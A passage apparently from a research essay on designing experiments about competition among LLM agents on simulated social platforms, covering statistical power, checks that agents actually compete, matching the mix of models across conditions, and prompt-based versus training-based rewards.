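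Detecting small effects takes many runs. Suppose the final variance has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs (another invented number). The difference between two five-run averages then has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 difference we want to detect. We would need about 98 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same networks, personas and starting opinions in each condition would reduce that number. If the results of matched runs had a correlation of 0.8, about 20 runs per condition would be enough. The correlation could well be lower, because even repeated runs with identical settings often ended differently in the experiments by Zou and colleagues.

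Researchers would also have to check that the agents compete. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave agents individual payoffs in two economic games. The agents tended to cooperate when they played several rounds and the game was not zero-sum. If agents with a competitive reward behaved this way on a social platform, a null result would show that the reward failed to create competition, not that competition has no effect. To help detect this, researchers could compare how often agents with and without the reward win likes against the same opponents.

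Experiments that compare conditions with and without competition should use the same mix of language models in each. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, combined several models on a platform where agents earned no reward for engagement. In groups with four models, the model behind an agent explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, compared with 5.6% for its persona. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received about 1.4 times their proportional share of comments in groups of two or three models. If one condition had more of these agents than another, the resulting difference in comments could be mistaken for an effect of competition.

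Finally, researchers can deliver the reward through the prompt or through training. Announcing points in the prompt tests how a model responds when it knows it is competing, while training on successful posts tests what it learns from winning. If researchers use training, they should give the version without a reward the same amount of training on randomly chosen posts. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the main weakness of *Moloch's Bargain*.
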